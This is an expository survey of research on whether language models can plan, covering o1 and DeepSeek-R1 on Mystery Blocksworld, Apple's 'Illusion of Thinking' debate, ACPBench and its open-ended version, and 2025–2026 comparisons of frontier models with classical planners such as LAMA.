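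This reply works only if the model learned the rule and not just the look of the example, and the evidence on that is mixed. GPT-4 copied a plan that didn't fit the problem, and GPT-3.5 Instruct couldn't repeat a procedure that it had seen done once. But GPT-4 also used a general method for taking apart and rebuilding towers on problems that needed only half of it. Berti and colleagues favour a stricter standard, under which an ability counts as emergent if researchers can identify a mechanism inside the model that produces it. The planning studies here examined only the models' answers, which can be the same whether a model has learned a rule or imitated a good example.

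## September 2024 and 2025: reasoning models take the test

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI kept its method secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained a similar model, R1, and *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the process. The model received many artificial problems and generated a chain of thought and an answer for each. A program checked only the answers, not the chains of thought, and training then made outputs with right answers more likely and those with wrong answers less likely.

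Newer models have surpassed the 2024 and 2025 scores in this section. For example, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash averages 97% on four PlanBench datasets, including Mystery Blocksworld.

### o1 on the original problems

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested both OpenAI models within about a week of their release. The results are in *LLMs Still Can’t Plan; Can LRMs?*, where "LRM" stands for large reasoning model. Each set has 600 problems with three to five blocks:

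| Names in the prompt | Worked examples | o1-preview | o1-mini | Average time, o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 587 (97.8%) | 340 (56.7%) | 40 seconds |
| Misleading words | None | 317 (52.8%) | 115 (19.2%) | 83 seconds |
| Misleading words | One | 247 (41.2%) | Not tested | 82 seconds |
| New random strings | None | 224 (37.3%) | 21 (3.5%) | 111 seconds |

(The paper gives the one-shot score as 41.6%, but 247 out of 600 is 41.2%. The last score for o1-mini comes from a leaderboard that the group published later.)

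No earlier model had solved more than 63% of the ordinary problems or 5% of those with misleading words. Most earlier models needed a worked example to solve any Mystery Blocksworld problems, but o1-preview solved 70 fewer with an example than without. OpenAI advised users to keep prompts for o1 simple and direct, and the model evidently didn't need a solved problem to understand the rules.

The group generated new random strings to check for contamination, because the misleading words had been public for some time and OpenAI's training data might have included Mystery Blocksworld problems and their solutions. Since o1-preview couldn't have memorized the new strings, its score of 37.3% is the best evidence in the study that it was using the stated rules. But the drop from 52.8% doesn't prove that contamination had raised the earlier score, because random strings had been harder for GPT-4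 too.

In one printed answer to a problem with misleading words, o1-preview correctly listed the preconditions and effects of all four actions and gave a correct plan. In 2023, GPT-4 had filled a similar record with false statements.

o1-preview didn't always follow the format instructions, so the group changed its method and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to translate the answers into PDDL before the software checked them. The translation could have introduced a few errors, but there can't have been many on the ordinary problems, where o1-preview scored 97.8%.

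### Longer plans

A model could do well on small problems by remembering solutions to similar ones, but this is harder with larger problems because the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with the number of blocks. The group gave o1-preview 110 problems with ordinary names and 6 to 20 blocks. The shortest plan for each problem had 20 to 40 actions. The model solved 26 (23.6%), mostly ones that needed fewer than 28 actions.

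The extra chances for a mistake in a longer plan explain little of the drop. Most of the original problems needed eight actions or fewer. If o1-preview had made mistakes at the same rate per action on the longer problems, it would have solved around 90% of them.

In one printed failure by o1-preview, six blocks form a single tower. From the bottom up, the order is a, c, e, f, b, d, and the goal is e, f, a, c, b, d. The plan begins correctly by taking d off, putting it down, and taking b off f. Its fourth action is to stack b on c, where b belongs in the end, but this is impossible because c is still under e and f. Replacing the fourth, fifth and sixth actions with putting b on the table would have given a valid plan of 20 actions, the shortest possible. GPT-3 made the same kind of mistake with its tower in 2022, trying to achieve part of the goal too early.

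Two other things may have lowered the score. The longer problems were in PDDL, while the original ones were in English. Also, o1-preview seemed to have a limit on its reasoning tokens, the words and pieces of words in its hidden chain of thought. The number of tokens rose with the length of the shortest plan on Mystery Blocksworld but levelled off on harder problems. The researchers thought that such a limit might be lowering both the model's accuracy and its cost.

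### Problems with no solution

Some planning problems have no solution, and the right answer is to say so. A model that has learned only what plans look like will produce a plan anyway, and earlier models nearly always did. To test this, the group made 100 of the original problems unsolvable by adding a fact to each goal. In the printed example, d has to be on c while c is on d.

With ordinary names, o1-preview recognized 27 of the 100 problems as impossible. It returned an empty plan for 19 and a full plan, which was necessarily wrong, for the other 54. With random strings, it recognized 16 and also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

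Some of o1-preview's justifications were strange. In one case, it counted a as "on" c because a was on b and b was on c. In another, it counted a goal fact as achieved because the fact had been true at some point during the plan. The group had switched to PDDL for this test to rule out such loose readings.

The prompt probably lowered the score. It told the model to find a plan, answer with a sequence of actions, and provide nothing else. A model that followed these instructions could not say that the problem was impossible, and an empty plan may have been the closest it could come. The researchers counted empty plans as wrong because they are correct only when the goal is already met. If all 19 empty plans were attempts to say that there was no plan, the score would be 46%, which is still poor for contradictions that anyone can see without searching.

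### Time and cost

The planning program Fast Downward solved every problem in all three 600-problem sets. It took 0.265 seconds on average on a personal computer, whatever the names were. o1-preview took about 150 times as long with ordinary names and 420 times as long with random strings. This difference is between two and three orders of magnitude, though the paper calls it "many orders of magnitude".

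Cost had hardly mattered with earlier models. Running 100 problems cost $0.44 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $1.80 with GPT-4, but $42.12 with o1-preview. OpenAI charged for the reasoning tokens, even though users could not see them or control how many the model used. The group spent $1,897.55 on its o1 experiments in less than a week.

This comparison favours the planner, which needs someone to write the problem in PDDL first, while o1-preview could work from an English description. The researchers suggested having a cheaper language model translate the problem into PDDL and the planner search for a solution. For problems that are hard to write in PDDL, they recommended running a cheap model in a loop with a validator. In their earlier tests, GPT-4 had solved 70% of Logistics problems this way. Unlike o1-preview, both arrangements guarantee that any plan they return is valid, provided the translation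 is right.

*On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (2024) found that o1-preview followed a domain's rules better than GPT-4 did but often included unnecessary actions, which PlanBench's main score doesn't penalize. o1-preview also had trouble in domains with complicated spatial layouts.

### DeepSeek-R1

The following year, the group published a longer evaluation, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025). The main addition is DeepSeek-R1, and the OpenAI models are still o1-preview and o1-mini. The leaderboard in the group's code repository, *LLMs and Planning*, has no entry for the full version of o1 either.

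| Test, no worked example | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Misleading words | 52.8% | 43.3% |
| Random strings | 37.3% | 25.8% |
| 110 longer problems | 23.6% | 53.6% |

R1 solved more than twice as many of the longer problems as o1-preview but did worse on problems with changed names. A model can therefore be better at longer problems without being better at renamed ones.

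Valmeekam and colleagues also asked whether the reasoning models' accuracy was worth the price. In a case study, other methods that used extra computation while answering did just as well for the same cost. One simple method is to have an ordinary model generate many candidate plans and then select one. The team also improved o1's results by building it into a larger system, even though OpenAI had advised users to keep things simple.

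### Retrieval or reasoning

Until o1, the Arizona State group had described language models as approximate retrievers. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) explains the term by contrast with a database, which returns exactly what was stored in it. A language model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, so its output can be a new mixture of text from its training data. A plan produced this way may be correct, but only because it resembles other correct plans.

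The group called o1 an approximate reasoner instead. It guessed that OpenAI had trained the model to choose between possible steps in a chain of thought, much as the Go program AlphaGo learned to choose between moves. The group kept the word "approximate" because nothing guarantees that the steps are right. This account of how the model works was speculation because OpenAI kept its method secret, so the scores are the only evidence for the distinction.

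A model that retrieves plans should do worse when a problem looks unfamiliar, whether because the names have changed or because the problem is larger than usual. A model that works from the rules should score about the same whatever the names are, and should spend more computation on problems that require more search. The results for o1-preview fell in between. It solved hundreds of problems in a vocabulary it had never seen, which is hard to explain as retrieval of Blocksworld plans, but it solved fewer than half as many as with ordinary names.

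Reading a model's chain of thought seems like a more direct test. Kambhampati and colleagues print part of what R1 wrote for a Mystery Blocksworld problem in which block c has to go on block a but has block d on top of it. GPT-4 had failed a similar problem by moving the wrong block. R1's output was long and repetitive, but R1 checked whether each action's preconditions held and eventually reached the right plan.

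They warn against taking such text at face value, based on experiments with mazes. The group trained small models on mazes, each paired with a correct path and a record of how a standard search program had found it. The trained models sometimes gave a correct path after an invalid search record. The group then trained other models with the records swapped, so that each maze was paired with the search record of a different maze. These models found correct paths about as often as those trained on the right records. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed right and swapped records.

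The experiment shows that intermediate text can improve a model's answers without describing how the model found them. This may not apply to R1's text, since R1 is a far larger model that first learned from ordinary language. As of May 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether a model that writes word by word can search systematically and backtrack. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) describes one side as holding that it can't, while the other points to results in mathematics and competitive programming.

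### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. Their prompts were much like those of the Arizona State group, with the rules, a small worked example and a new problem. A simulator checked every move.

One puzzle was Blocks World, but in a different form from PlanBench's. Blocks could stand in only three places, so a model couldn't spread them all out on a table and build the goal from the bottom up. In the four-block puzzle, B is on A, D is on C, and the third place is empty. The goal is a tower of D, B, C and A, from the bottom up, in the first place. It takes at least seven moves:

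| Move | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A B | C D | |
| B to the second place | A | C D B | |
| A to the third place | | C D B | A |
| B to the third place | | C D | A B |
| D to the first place | D | C | A B |
| B to the first place | D B | C | A |
| C to the first place | D B C | | A |
| A to the first place | D B C A | | |

Four moves would be enough on an open table, where the tower can stand anywhere. The lack of space may be why R1 got this puzzle right only 44% of the time, although it solved 99% of PlanBench's problems with three to five blocks. So the number of blocks is a poor guide to difficulty across tests.

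The other puzzles were Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, the solver swaps two rows of checkers, and in River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat.

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its chain of thought on and off, and compared R1 with DeepSeek's ordinary model, V3. The ordinary versions did as well or better on the smallest puzzles and wrote much less. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, both scored close to zero, which the researchers called a collapse. For R1, this happened at about 9 disks in Tower of Hanoi and 30 blocks in Blocks World.

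As the puzzles got larger, the models' chains of thought first grew longer, then shrank as accuracy approached zero, even though the models mostly had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a limit on how much reasoning effort the models could apply. But length may not measure effort. In another of the Arizona State maze experiments, a model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long search records for a field with no walls.

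Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models a method for solving two of the puzzles, and accuracy hardly changed. They concluded that the models had trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them. For Tower of Hanoi, the prompt contained the standard procedure, which determines every move. For Checker Jumping, the method was to try each possible move and backtrack when stuck. A model following it still has to search for the solution, so that result is weak evidence about whether a model can execute a known one.

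"The Illusion of Thinking" used puzzles partly to avoid contamination, but it also says that solutions to these puzzles probably exist in the training data. Claude almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The paper suggests that the models did badly on River Crossing because large versions of it are rare on the web. If that is the reason, the result is evidence that the models relied on recall even though the prompt gave them the full rules.

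### The replies to Apple

Critics objected first to the length of the answers. Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. A limit of 64,000 tokens leaves fewer than two tokens per move, but each move must name a disk and two pegs. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, did very well on 15 disks when the prompt asked for a short program that prints the moves. This shows that the models had learned the procedure. But the program is a standard beginners' exercise, so the models probably recalled it, and their success doesn't show that they could work out an unfamiliar plan.

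In a revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that accuracy collapses well before the limit matters. A puzzle with eight disks takes only 255 moves, and the models usually made their first mistake around move 40 or 50.

As with tall towers of blocks, a small, steady error rate could produce much of this pattern. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks but only 8% with eight, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random slips by having R1 always choose its most likely next token, and it still failed at eight disks. But the most likely token can also be wrong. A steady error rate also doesn't fully explain the results, because Claude was nearly perfect at five disks and sometimes failed earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

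The objection to River Crossing was more damaging. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, so no answer could be right. The Arizona State group had also used impossible problems, but on purpose, and a model could earn credit by recognizing them.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases too, and noted that the models already failed with three pairs, a solvable case. In one example with only two pairs, Claude sent both actors across the river and then flagged a problem, although both agents were still on the starting bank and no rule had been broken. The model misapplied a rule from the prompt before it needed a long plan.

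Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, accepted that performance drops sharply but blamed the design of the experiment, and proposed calling the drop an "agentic gap" instead of a limit on reasoning. When critics argued that the models should have tools, Shojaee and colleagues replied that they were testing whether a model can follow the steps itself, as a teacher might ban software from an exam on integration. Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different abilities. A person who needs a plan won't mind if the model writes a program to find it, but a test of whether the model can keep track of preconditions has to exclude such a program.

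Without the impossible and overlong puzzles, the drop in accuracy still holds for the models Apple tested when they write out their answers move by move. The revised paper also suggests that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning, but the results don't establish that. *The rise of reasoning machines*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that individual failures can't prove that a model doesn't reason, and that small, contained problems are enough to show that it sometimes does. Another reason for doubt is that R1 scored more than twice as high on the longer Blocksworld problems as o1-preview, a model only a few months older. At least part of the limit therefore depended on the model and its training.

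## 2023 to 2026: testing single steps of reasoning about actions and change

A validator can show that a plan failed at its third action, but not why the model chose that action. When GPT-4 tried to pick up a covered block, it might have overlooked the precondition, lost track of the blocks or copied the worked example, and the result would look the same. Correct plans are also hard to interpret, because the model may have copied those too. Some researchers therefore ask models about one step at a time, such as whether an action is possible now or what it would change. This is called reasoning about actions and change. PlanBench includes a few such questions alongside its planning problems, while the benchmarks below consist almost entirely of them.

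### TRAC and ActionReasoningBench

*TRAC* (2022), an early benchmark of this kind for language models, has four tasks about preconditions and effects, mostly in Blocksworld and with yes-or-no answers. *ProRAC* (2025), which presents a method for answering such questions, describes three of the tasks. In projection, the model must decide whether certain facts are true after a series of actions; in executability, whether an action's preconditions hold; and in plan verification, whether a series of actions reaches a goal. The fourth task, goal recognition, is to infer what someone is trying to achieve.

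ActionReasoningBench, from 2024, has six tasks in eight domains, and its questions cover many more facts at once than TRAC's. Most of the questions concern the situation after a series of actions, which brings back part of the original problem, because a wrong answer could come from a mistake at any point in the series. Some answers are free text that another language model grades, and it can make mistakes too.

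### ACPBench

*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) separated the steps more thoroughly. The team at IBM Research generated questions from PDDL files for 13 domains: 11 standard ones, the household game AlfWorld, and Swap, a new domain in which people trade items. Five researchers wrote the English templates by hand after templates from a language model needed a lot of correction.

There are seven tasks, each with yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Suppose that c is on b, b is on a, a is on the table, the hand is empty, and the goal is to have c on a. Questions of each type could then be:

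| Task | Yes-or-no question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Can the hand unstack b from a now? | No, c is on b |
| Progression | Will b be clear after the hand unstacks c from it? | Yes |
| Reachability of a fact | Could a ever be on c? | Yes |
| Reachability of an action | Could the hand ever stack a on itself? | No |
| Validation | Is "unstack c from b, stack c on a" a plan? | No, b is still on a |
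| Justification | In "unstack c from b, put down c, unstack b from a, put down b, pick up c, stack c on a", can we leave out "put down b"? | No, the hand must be empty to pick up c |
| Landmarks | Does every plan make a clear at some point? | Yes |

Software can answer the first two types of question by looking up an action's preconditions and effects. Reachability is much harder in general, since a fact might become true only after a very long sequence of actions. For "yes" answers, Kokel and colleagues ran sequences of actions and recorded which facts became true. For many "no" answers, they ignored delete effects, as Valmeekam and colleagues had done when they rescored GPT-4's plans. If a fact can't become true even when nothing becomes false, it can't become true under the full rules either.

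These are the main results from 2024, for prompts with two solved examples that included reasoning. Guessing would score 50% on the yes-or-no questions and 25% on the multiple-choice ones.

| Task | GPT-4o, yes/no | GPT-4o, multiple choice | o1-preview, yes/no | o1-preview, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | 96.9% | 89.2% | 93.1% | 95.4% |
| Progression | 94.6% | 90.0% | 97.7% | 96.2% |
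| Reachability of a fact | 79.2% | 76.9% | 86.9% | 86.2% |
| Reachability of an action | 57.5% | 52.5% | 72.5% | 85.0% |
| Validation | 61.5% | 53.8% | 90.0% | 63.1% |
| Justification | 88.5% | 80.8% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| Landmarks | 95.4% | 79.2% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

GPT-4o was nearly always right about a single action, but it did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about which actions could ever become possible. On average, o1-preview scored about eight points higher than GPT-4o on the yes-or-no questions. Kokel and colleagues wrote that o1-preview made no notable progress on these questions, but that is true only when it is compared with the best ordinary model on each task.

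The solved examples mattered for some models and formats. Without examples or a request for reasoning, GPT-4o's average on the yes-or-no questions fell from 82% to 67%, while its multiple-choice average hardly changed. Neither of o1-preview's averages changed by more than three points. In a smaller experiment with LLaMA 3 70B and one of IBM's Granite models, Kokel and colleagues varied the examples and the reasoning separately. Two examples that showed only the answers, without reasoning, worked best for these models.

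ACPBench's English prompts also state fewer rules than the Arizona State prompts do. The sample description of Blocksworld mentions only that blocks can be on the table or on each other and that one robotic arm can move them. It leaves out the rule that the arm can't take a block from the middle of a stack. ACPBench has exact answers, like a planning test, but answering correctly depends partly on everyday knowledge, as it does in a common-sense benchmark.

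Kokel and colleagues also fine-tuned a Granite model with 8 billion parameters on questions from eight of the domains. It then correctly answered 68 of the 70 yes-or-no questions about Blocksworld. On PlanBench, the same model solved only 44 of 600 Blocksworld problems, up from 24 before the training. Differences in the prompts may explain part of this gap, but it is large, which suggests that a model can judge almost any single step it is given and still be unable to plan.

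### Open answers

A planner has to find the possible actions itself, and a model that can judge whether one action is possible may still fail to list them all. This is likely one reason *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses open-ended questions. It keeps the seven tasks from ACPBench and adds one about choosing the next action, with 130 questions for each task and 1,040 in total. Every prompt contained two solved examples, one from Logistics and one from Grid, a domain in which a robot needs keys to open locked positions. Most questions were about other domains, so the examples showed the answer format but nothing about the domain being tested.

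These are scores from the February 2026 revision. GPT OSS 120B is an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI.

| Task | What the model has to write | GPT-4o | o1-preview | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Every action that is possible now | 25% | 44% | 0% |
| Progression | Every fact that an action makes true or false | 78% | 89% | 79% |
| Reachability of a fact | A fact that can never become true, or "None" | 32% | 66% | 68% |
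| Reachability of an action | An action that can never become possible, or "None" | 1% | 12% | 13% |
| Validation | The position of the first impossible action | 62% | 26% | 70% |
| Justification | The plan without one or two unnecessary actions | 54% | 46% | 5% |
| Landmarks | A fact that every plan must make true and that isn't in the start or the goal | 29% | 56% | 49% |
| Next action | An action that brings the goal one step closer | 55% | 80% | 78% |

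Guessing helps much less here. When the task is to give the next action, choosing randomly among the possible actions would be right about 24% of the time, averaged over the domains, but a model first has to work out which actions are possible. A model can still earn points with a few stock answers. Of o1-preview's 16 correct answers about unreachable actions, nine were "None" and four were that a block can't be stacked on itself or unstacked from itself.

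Some of the low scores probably have little to do with reasoning. In 86% of its wrong answers on validation, o1-preview was off by one position. The printed example counts positions from zero, which could explain some of these errors. It can't explain all of them, because some answers were one too high and others one too low. If near misses counted as correct, o1-preview would score about 90%, the same as on the yes-or-no questions.

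The limit on answer length may have mattered more. Kokel and colleagues allowed 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for the GPT OSS models, whereas o1-preview had used an average of 5,705 on ACPBench's multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored below DeepSeek's ordinary model, V3, on six of the eight tasks, which would be strange unless R1 often ran out of tokens. GPT OSS 120B's score of zero on the applicability task is just as suspicious, because a model that usually picks a good next action must be able to identify at least some of the possible ones.

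Applicability is also the most strictly scored task, since one missing action makes the whole answer wrong. o1-preview gave the full list for all ten questions in Blocksworld, which averaged fewer than five possible actions, but for none in AlfWorld, which averaged 66. Kokel and colleagues also tried giving partial credit, dividing the number of actions shared by the model's list and the correct list by the number that appeared in either. This raised o1-preview's overall score from 44% to 57%.

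Stating the full rules in PDDL files helped DeepSeek V3, which averaged 39% with only the English description, 44% with only the PDDL files, and 47% with both. In 2022, Silver and colleagues had found no clear benefit from adding the rules to Codex's prompts.

### One ability or two

The scores on ACPBench Hard range from almost nothing to nearly 90%. The simplest explanation is that there is one planning ability and some tasks demand more of it. In July 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, argued that there are two abilities, and that only one of them improves much as models get larger or reason for longer. (This group, from Monash University, is not the one that tested household plans in 2022.)

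They gave all 1,040 questions to models from three open-weight families: Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and IBM's Granite. The models had between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters and worked under three conditions:

- **Direct:** a few-shot prompt whose examples showed only the answers, with the model's thinking mode off.
- **Chain of thought:** a few-shot prompt whose examples included reasoning, with thinking mode on.
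- **Scratchpad:** a coding agent that could write files, with instructions to record which states it had visited, which it still had to explore and which were dead ends.

The first two conditions differ in both the examples and the thinking mode, so the study can't show how much the reasoning in the examples contributed.

To analyse the answers, Huang and colleagues used item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It estimates an ability *θ* for each test taker and a difficulty *b* for each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here, a test taker is one model under one condition. In the simplest version, the probability of a correct answer is

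*p* = σ(*θ* − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. If ability is two units higher, it is 88%.

With two abilities, each question has two difficulties, and Huang and colleagues multiplied the two probabilities:

*p* = σ(*θ*₁ − *b*₁) × σ(*θ*₂ − *b*₂).

Suppose a model's first ability is three units above what a question demands and its second is two units below. The two factors are 95% and 12%, so the model will answer correctly about 11% of the time. Improving the first ability alone can't raise that probability above 12%.

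The calculation doesn't provide names for the abilities, so Huang and colleagues interpreted each one from the tasks that demanded it. They called the first operational reasoning, which means judging whether an action is possible and what it changes. Validation, progression and choosing the next action demanded more of this ability. Landmarks and both kinds of reachability demanded more of the second, structural enumeration, which means working out what can and can't happen across all the states a problem allows. Applicability demanded a lot of both, which makes sense because listing every possible action requires searching through the candidates and judging each one.

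Operational ability rose steeply with size and reasoning, while structural ability stayed flat or fell. Huang and colleagues fitted a regression to the estimates, with these coefficients:

| | Operational ability | Structural ability |
|---|---|---|
| Model size (logarithm) | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Chain of thought, compared with direct | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Scratchpad, compared with direct | +1.97 | −1.19 |

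Qwen3.5 27B, for example, got 99% right with chain of thought on the quarter of the questions that demanded the least structural ability. On the quarter that demanded the most, it got about 5% right, and only 1% with the scratchpad.

On questions about unreachable actions, the models averaged 62% in the yes-or-no format and 3% with open answers. Guessing can't explain the whole difference, so the models could apparently recognize some answers that they couldn't find. A model that knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 62% on yes-or-no questions, but it should also get about 25% of the open questions right.

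### How strong the evidence is

Huang and colleagues also tested their interpretation by using a planning program to compute every fact that could become true and putting the list in the prompt. Qwen's accuracy at judging whether facts were reachable rose from 55% to 70%. With an incomplete list, it fell to 37%, presumably because the model took missing facts to be unreachable. When Qwen had to write its own program to produce the list, it scored 35%, mostly because it translated the problem into code incorrectly.

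They concluded that a model can use such a list but can't produce one, and that structural ability depends only on who makes the list. The other results fit this conclusion less well. The complete list didn't help with landmarks (54% without it, 52% with it) and added only three points on unreachable actions. A loop in which the model analysed its failures and tried again raised the landmarks score to 65% without a list, and the estimates of both abilities went up.

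There is modest statistical evidence for two abilities. The formula with one ability correctly predicted 84.7% of the answers that Huang and colleagues had held back, and the product of two predicted 86.1%. They also cite BIC, which penalizes a formula for every number it has to estimate, more heavily as the sample grows. Their published values imply a sample size of nine, apparently the number of models in the original analysis. With a sample size of 27, for nine models under three conditions, the same calculation would favour a single ability.

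They also tried adding the two abilities instead of multiplying them, so that strength in one could make up for weakness in the other. This did hardly better than using a single ability, which they took as a sign that the two can't substitute for each other. But their formula gives both abilities the same weight in every question, so it depends only on their sum, which acts as a single ability. A fair test would let some questions depend more on one ability than on the other.

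The study covers one benchmark, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the way its makers divided the tasks may partly explain the two groups. They tested no model above 27 billion parameters, leaving out larger proprietary systems such as GPT-5.5 because of cost and to keep the work reproducible. Structural ability might start to improve at a size or with a kind of training that they didn't test. Older scores on ACPBench Hard give some reason to expect this, since o1-preview got about twice as many questions right as GPT-4o on landmarks and on the reachability of facts, a larger gain than on progression. The largest models of 2026 also solve whole planning problems that no model in this study could have solved, though a model can sometimes find a plan without knowing everything that is reachable.

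## 2025 and 2026: language models compared with planning programs

The planner Fast Downward solved every problem in the Arizona State group's sets of 600, so those sets couldn't show whether a language model can outperform a planner. A test of that needs problems that planners also fail to solve. Corrêa and colleagues published one in November 2025, in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. GPT-5 solved one more task than LAMA, a well-known planner from 2010. For the 2026 revision, they added newer models and changed the title to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*.

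A few months earlier, in March 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had been much less impressed. They wrote in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* that language models fail to plan reliably even when the prompt defines the task in detail, and that explicit reasoning had not solved the problem.

### The tasks

The test uses eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new tasks for each, 360 in all, with the same range of sizes as the competition's. Because the tasks are new, the models are unlikely to have seen them in training, though they may well have seen the domains.

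| Domain | What the plan has to do | Largest size | Longest plan LAMA found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 477 blocks | 1,194 actions |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 284 children | 252 |
| Floortile | Have robots paint floor tiles in a pattern | 899 tiles | 62 |
| Miconic | Take elevator passengers to their floors | 470 passengers | 1,438 |
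| Rovers | Have planetary rovers collect samples, take images and send data | 29 rovers | 1,194 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 78 boxes | 860 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 474 spanners | 21 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 49 vehicles | 212 |

Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked the plans. The planners had 30 minutes per task. LAMA ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory. It normally keeps searching for better plans after finding one, but Corrêa and colleagues stopped it at the first because any valid plan counted.

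The models had no time limit, but this hardly helped those tested in the 2025 version. GPT-5 always answered within 30 minutes and Gemini 2.5 Pro within 10. DeepSeek-R1 took longer than 30 minutes on a few tasks, all of which it got wrong.

### A prompt with examples from other domains

The prompt tells the model that it is a highly skilled professor of AI planning, then gives the domain file and the task file in PDDL. Next come two worked examples, one from Gripper and one from Logistics, each with its own domain file, task file and plan. The prompt ends with a checklist against common mistakes:

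1. Write the plan in the same format as the examples.
2. Put it between two tags.
3. Use only the actions of the domain in question, with the right number of objects.
4. Make sure that every action is possible when it is taken and that the plan reaches the goal.

This few-shot prompt includes the full rules, like the Arizona State prompts, but its examples only show what a plan looks like and how it relates to a domain file. In 2022, GPT-3 could solve a Blocksworld problem by copying the example's four verbs and changing the colours. Copying a Gripper plan into Blocksworld fails at the first action, because Blocksworld has no robot that moves between rooms. The model therefore has to get the method for stacking blocks from the rules or from its training.

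The separation is less clear for Transport and Miconic. Both involve picking up, carrying and dropping off something, as do Gripper and Logistics, so a model could reuse the general pattern. But GPT-5 solved fewer tasks than LAMA in both domains, and its biggest advantages were in other domains.

Corrêa and colleagues reused the prompt from their March paper to keep the results comparable, and gave it to every model. The scores therefore don't measure how much the examples or the checklist helped. The prompt wasn't enough on its own, since GPT-3.5 also received it and solved nothing.

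### The results

These are the numbers of tasks solved, out of 360:

| Model or planner | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 (68%) | 231 (64%) |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 (65%) | 234 (65%) |
| GPT-5 | 205 (57%) | 152 (42%) |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 (57%) | 204 (57%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 (44%) | 93 (26%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 (43%) | 146 (41%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 (6%) | 0 |
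| GPT-3.5 | 0 | – |

(Renaming makes no difference to the planners.)

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the stronger planner, Scorpion Maidu, when the tasks used ordinary names, and three fewer when random strings replaced those names. Both differences are small, and a different choice of domains could easily reverse them.

The improvement was sudden. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, solved 20 tasks, and GPT-5, released that August, solved 205. Unlike GPT-4.1, GPT-5 is a reasoning model. Across all the companies in the table, every reasoning model solved at least 155 tasks, while the two other models solved at most 20. This fits the view of Corrêa and colleagues that training aimed at reasoning caused the improvement, but GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 surely differ in other ways too.

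*DeepPlanning*, Qwen's 2026 benchmark of travel and shopping plans, allows a cleaner comparison because it tests the same model with different levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5.2 averaged 48.2% at the high setting and 6.8% with reasoning off. However, Alibaba's own Qwen 3.5 Plus did slightly better without its thinking mode (37.6%) than with it (35.9%), so reasoning doesn't help every model on every kind of plan.

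The models also wrote several valid plans of more than 500 actions. To get half of all plans that long right, a model can make only about one mistake per 700 actions. In 2024, o1-preview mostly failed on problems that needed at least 28 actions.

### Where the models win and lose

GPT-5 and LAMA have almost the same total, but they solved different tasks. These are the scores from the 2025 version with ordinary names, out of 45 per domain:

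| Domain | LAMA | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 38 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 | 23 | 27 |
| Rovers | 34 | 14 | 6 | 9 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| Spanner | 15 | 45 | 30 | 38 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 22 | 16 |

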